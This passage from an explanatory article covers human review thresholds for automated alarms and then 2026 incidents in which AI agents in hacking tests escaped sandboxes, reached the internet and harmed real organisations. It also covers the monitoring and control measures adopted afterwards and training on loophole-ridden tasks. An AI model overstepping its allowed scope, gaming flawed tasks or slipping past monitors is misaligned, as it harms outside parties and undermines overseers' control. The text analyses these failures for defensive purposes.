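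Silent running is less informative for a system that controls something. When software proposes steering commands while a person drives, the person's steering determines what the camera records next. The engineer learns how often the software's commands differ from the driver's, but not how far the software would have drifted after its first error, which matters more because errors compound.

### When to hand over to a person

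Even a well-tested alarm will meet clips it should not decide alone. Let p be the probability that a clip shows a real fight. If a person who reviews the clip always gets it right, the three possible actions have these expected costs:

raise the alarm: (1 − p) × C_false

stay silent: p × C_missed

ask a person: C_review

Suppose a missed fight counts as a loss of 1,000 units, a wasted police visit as 20 and a human review as 1. If p is the probability that a fight is real, asking a person gives the lowest expected loss when p is between 0.1% and 95%. With no reviewer, the alarm should call the police when p exceeds about 2%. These thresholds hold only if p is calibrated for the street, so the raw scores of a network trained on balanced data can't be used as p.

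Too many false alarms can make human review impractical. Fifty cameras produce 864,000 five-second clips a day, and a detector that flags 1% of quiet clips would send about 8,640 of them for review. At ten seconds each, that is 24 hours of work each day. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, review would take about 15 minutes.

People who see almost nothing but false alarms may start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar problem in how its models' training tasks were reviewed. Automated monitors flagged faulty tasks, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, and the tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

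Running a simple filter first reduces the number of transcripts that need a more careful check. When Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for incidents, the first stage checked only for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. It passed 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, to a Claude model for review. The four known incidents involved seven runs, so fewer than one in a million of the transcripts that reached the second stage belonged to a known incident. People could not have read 9.2 million transcripts, but using a model means that the result depends on how well it judges them.

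Disagreement between detectors is another reason to hand the decision to a person. If the alarm reports a fight and the out-of-distribution detector finds nothing unusual, the town might call the police at once. But if a status detector reports that the fight is staged, a person should check, because ignoring the alarm could leave a real victim without help. Comparing detectors helps only if they make different mistakes. Two detectors that each miss 10% of fights will both miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they rely on the same shortcut.

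Handing over also requires somebody who can take over in time. A car at 15 m/s covers 75 m in the five seconds a distracted driver might need, so its software has to slow the car while it waits. A fall alarm can check whether the wearer is all right and call for help if they don't answer. In both cases the engineer has to decide in advance what the system will do if nobody responds.

### Keeping agents inside their task

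In 2026, the weak point for agents was often the test environment. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of that environment. On 31 August it announced changes for its own hacking exercises and for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards.

| Change | Failure it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No internet access by default, with a check before every evaluation | A connection that nobody knew was open | A flaw that the model discovers during the run |
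| A supervised attempt by the model to break out of the sandbox first | Known kinds of weakness in the sandbox | Weaknesses that the attempt does not find |
| Permitted targets and actions stated in every prompt | A model guessing what it may attack | A model that disregards the limits |
| A check that the task has a solution | A search for other targets when the task is impossible | A task that breaks partway through |
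| A live monitor that can stop the run | Harm that continues for hours unnoticed | Actions that the monitor misjudges |

To check isolation, testers need to try reaching the internet from every machine in the exercise, not just the agent's own, and with every set of credentials the agent could find there. In the third incident, the research model's own machine had no internet access, but the model got online through its target machines, which had access. Even this check can't rule out an unknown flaw. Anthropic cites OpenAI's disclosure that its models escaped a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown vulnerability.

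Some exercises need internet access. The UK AI Security Institute opened the connection on purpose in its tests, so a check for accidental access would not have helped. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer opens the connection by default.

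The new guidance on prompts distinguishes claims from instructions. The claim "You do not have internet access" misled the models when it turned out to be false, whereas the instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies whatever the agent finds. Anthropic's replays did not compare these two wordings, but they showed that a reminder of scope loses much of its effect within a few turns. That is a reason to have the surrounding software repeat the limits during a run and to block forbidden addresses at the network, which works regardless of the agent's reasoning.

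Checking beforehand that the task could be solved would probably not have prevented two of the four incidents, because the targets became unreachable during the run. An agent in that position needs permission to give up and a working command for doing so. With such permission, the research model always stopped in replays that began where its target vanished. When the replay began later, while the model was considering whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. Permission seems to work best before the agent has put much effort into an alternative.

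The live monitor examines each action before it runs. If it detects an attempt to escape or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that the monitor reliably catches the behaviour seen in the incidents, but gives no figure. The company built the monitor in response to those incidents, so they are a weak test of how it would handle something new.

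Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has an automatic mode that screens each action. This monitor was built for another purpose, and it would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's attack looked too much like an ordinary exercise, which the monitor had instructions to allow. The classifiers that block hacking in Anthropic's public models would have stopped all three models, but also the legitimate exercises.

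Speed is the main advantage of live monitoring. US Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter to the company that the earliest incident then known, from April 2026, had gone unnoticed for about three months. The fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August.

### Conduct that would be acceptable if it were real

All of these measures can fail, so the agent's own conduct also matters. An agent that bases its behavior on whether its surroundings seem real can do harm when it mistakes a real system for a simulated one. It is safer to require the agent to take only actions that would be acceptable if everything were real. Under this rule, it could still attack a machine that its instructions name as a target, but it could not publish a malicious package on the grounds that the repository is probably fake.

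Ordinary training can work against this rule. When an agent can complete a task only by cheating, the task rewards it for ignoring limits. Anthropic believes such tasks contributed to the incidents. In April 2026, the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults, including loopholes and broken instructions.

To see what faulty tasks can do, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that had loopholes, then put it through a simplified simulation of the OpenAI agents' attack on the software platform Hugging Face. The model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models tested did so. The experiment shows that training heavily on faulty tasks can produce such conduct, but it does not establish that the smaller number in normal training caused the incidents.

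The company also trains models on deliberately impossible tasks, where it rewards only accepting failure. It had a few early tasks of this kind when it trained Mythos 5, and made one version of the model with them and one without. Employees found the version trained without them more usable, partly because it had learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions. The company released that version, but now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake.

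A later experiment supports that judgement. Researchers took Mythos 5 from the midpoint of its training and trained it further with a broader set of tasks that teach a model to respect limits. Another model scored biased reasoning in simulated scenarios from 1 (best) to 10. The average was 5.2 at the midpoint, 4.1 for the released model and 2.8 for the version trained with the broader set. These scores measure how a model argues more than what it does.

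Newer models behave better in simulations, though unevenly. In programming tasks that a model could not finish without probing the boundary of its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to cross that boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. But in the simulated hacking exercises, Mythos 5.1 did harm after calling its surroundings fake. An agent that followed the rule would not have treated that judgment as permission.

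These results come from the company that makes the models. METR's investigation of the incidents could provide an outside check, but the report it published on 5 November 2026 was a separate one about AI-assisted research at Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Testing has also moved on to newer models, and the blogger thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* lists a section of the latest system card on the model's tendency to publish harmful material to public package registries.

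A direct test of the rule would use pairs of exercises, each with a tempting target outside the permitted scope. The exercises in a pair would be identical, except that one prompt would truthfully say that everything is simulated and the other would not mention simulation. An agent that had learned the rule would leave the target alone equally often in both. If it attacked more often when told of the simulation, its restraint would still depend on judging whether the target was real, and four Claude models have made that judgement on too little evidence.
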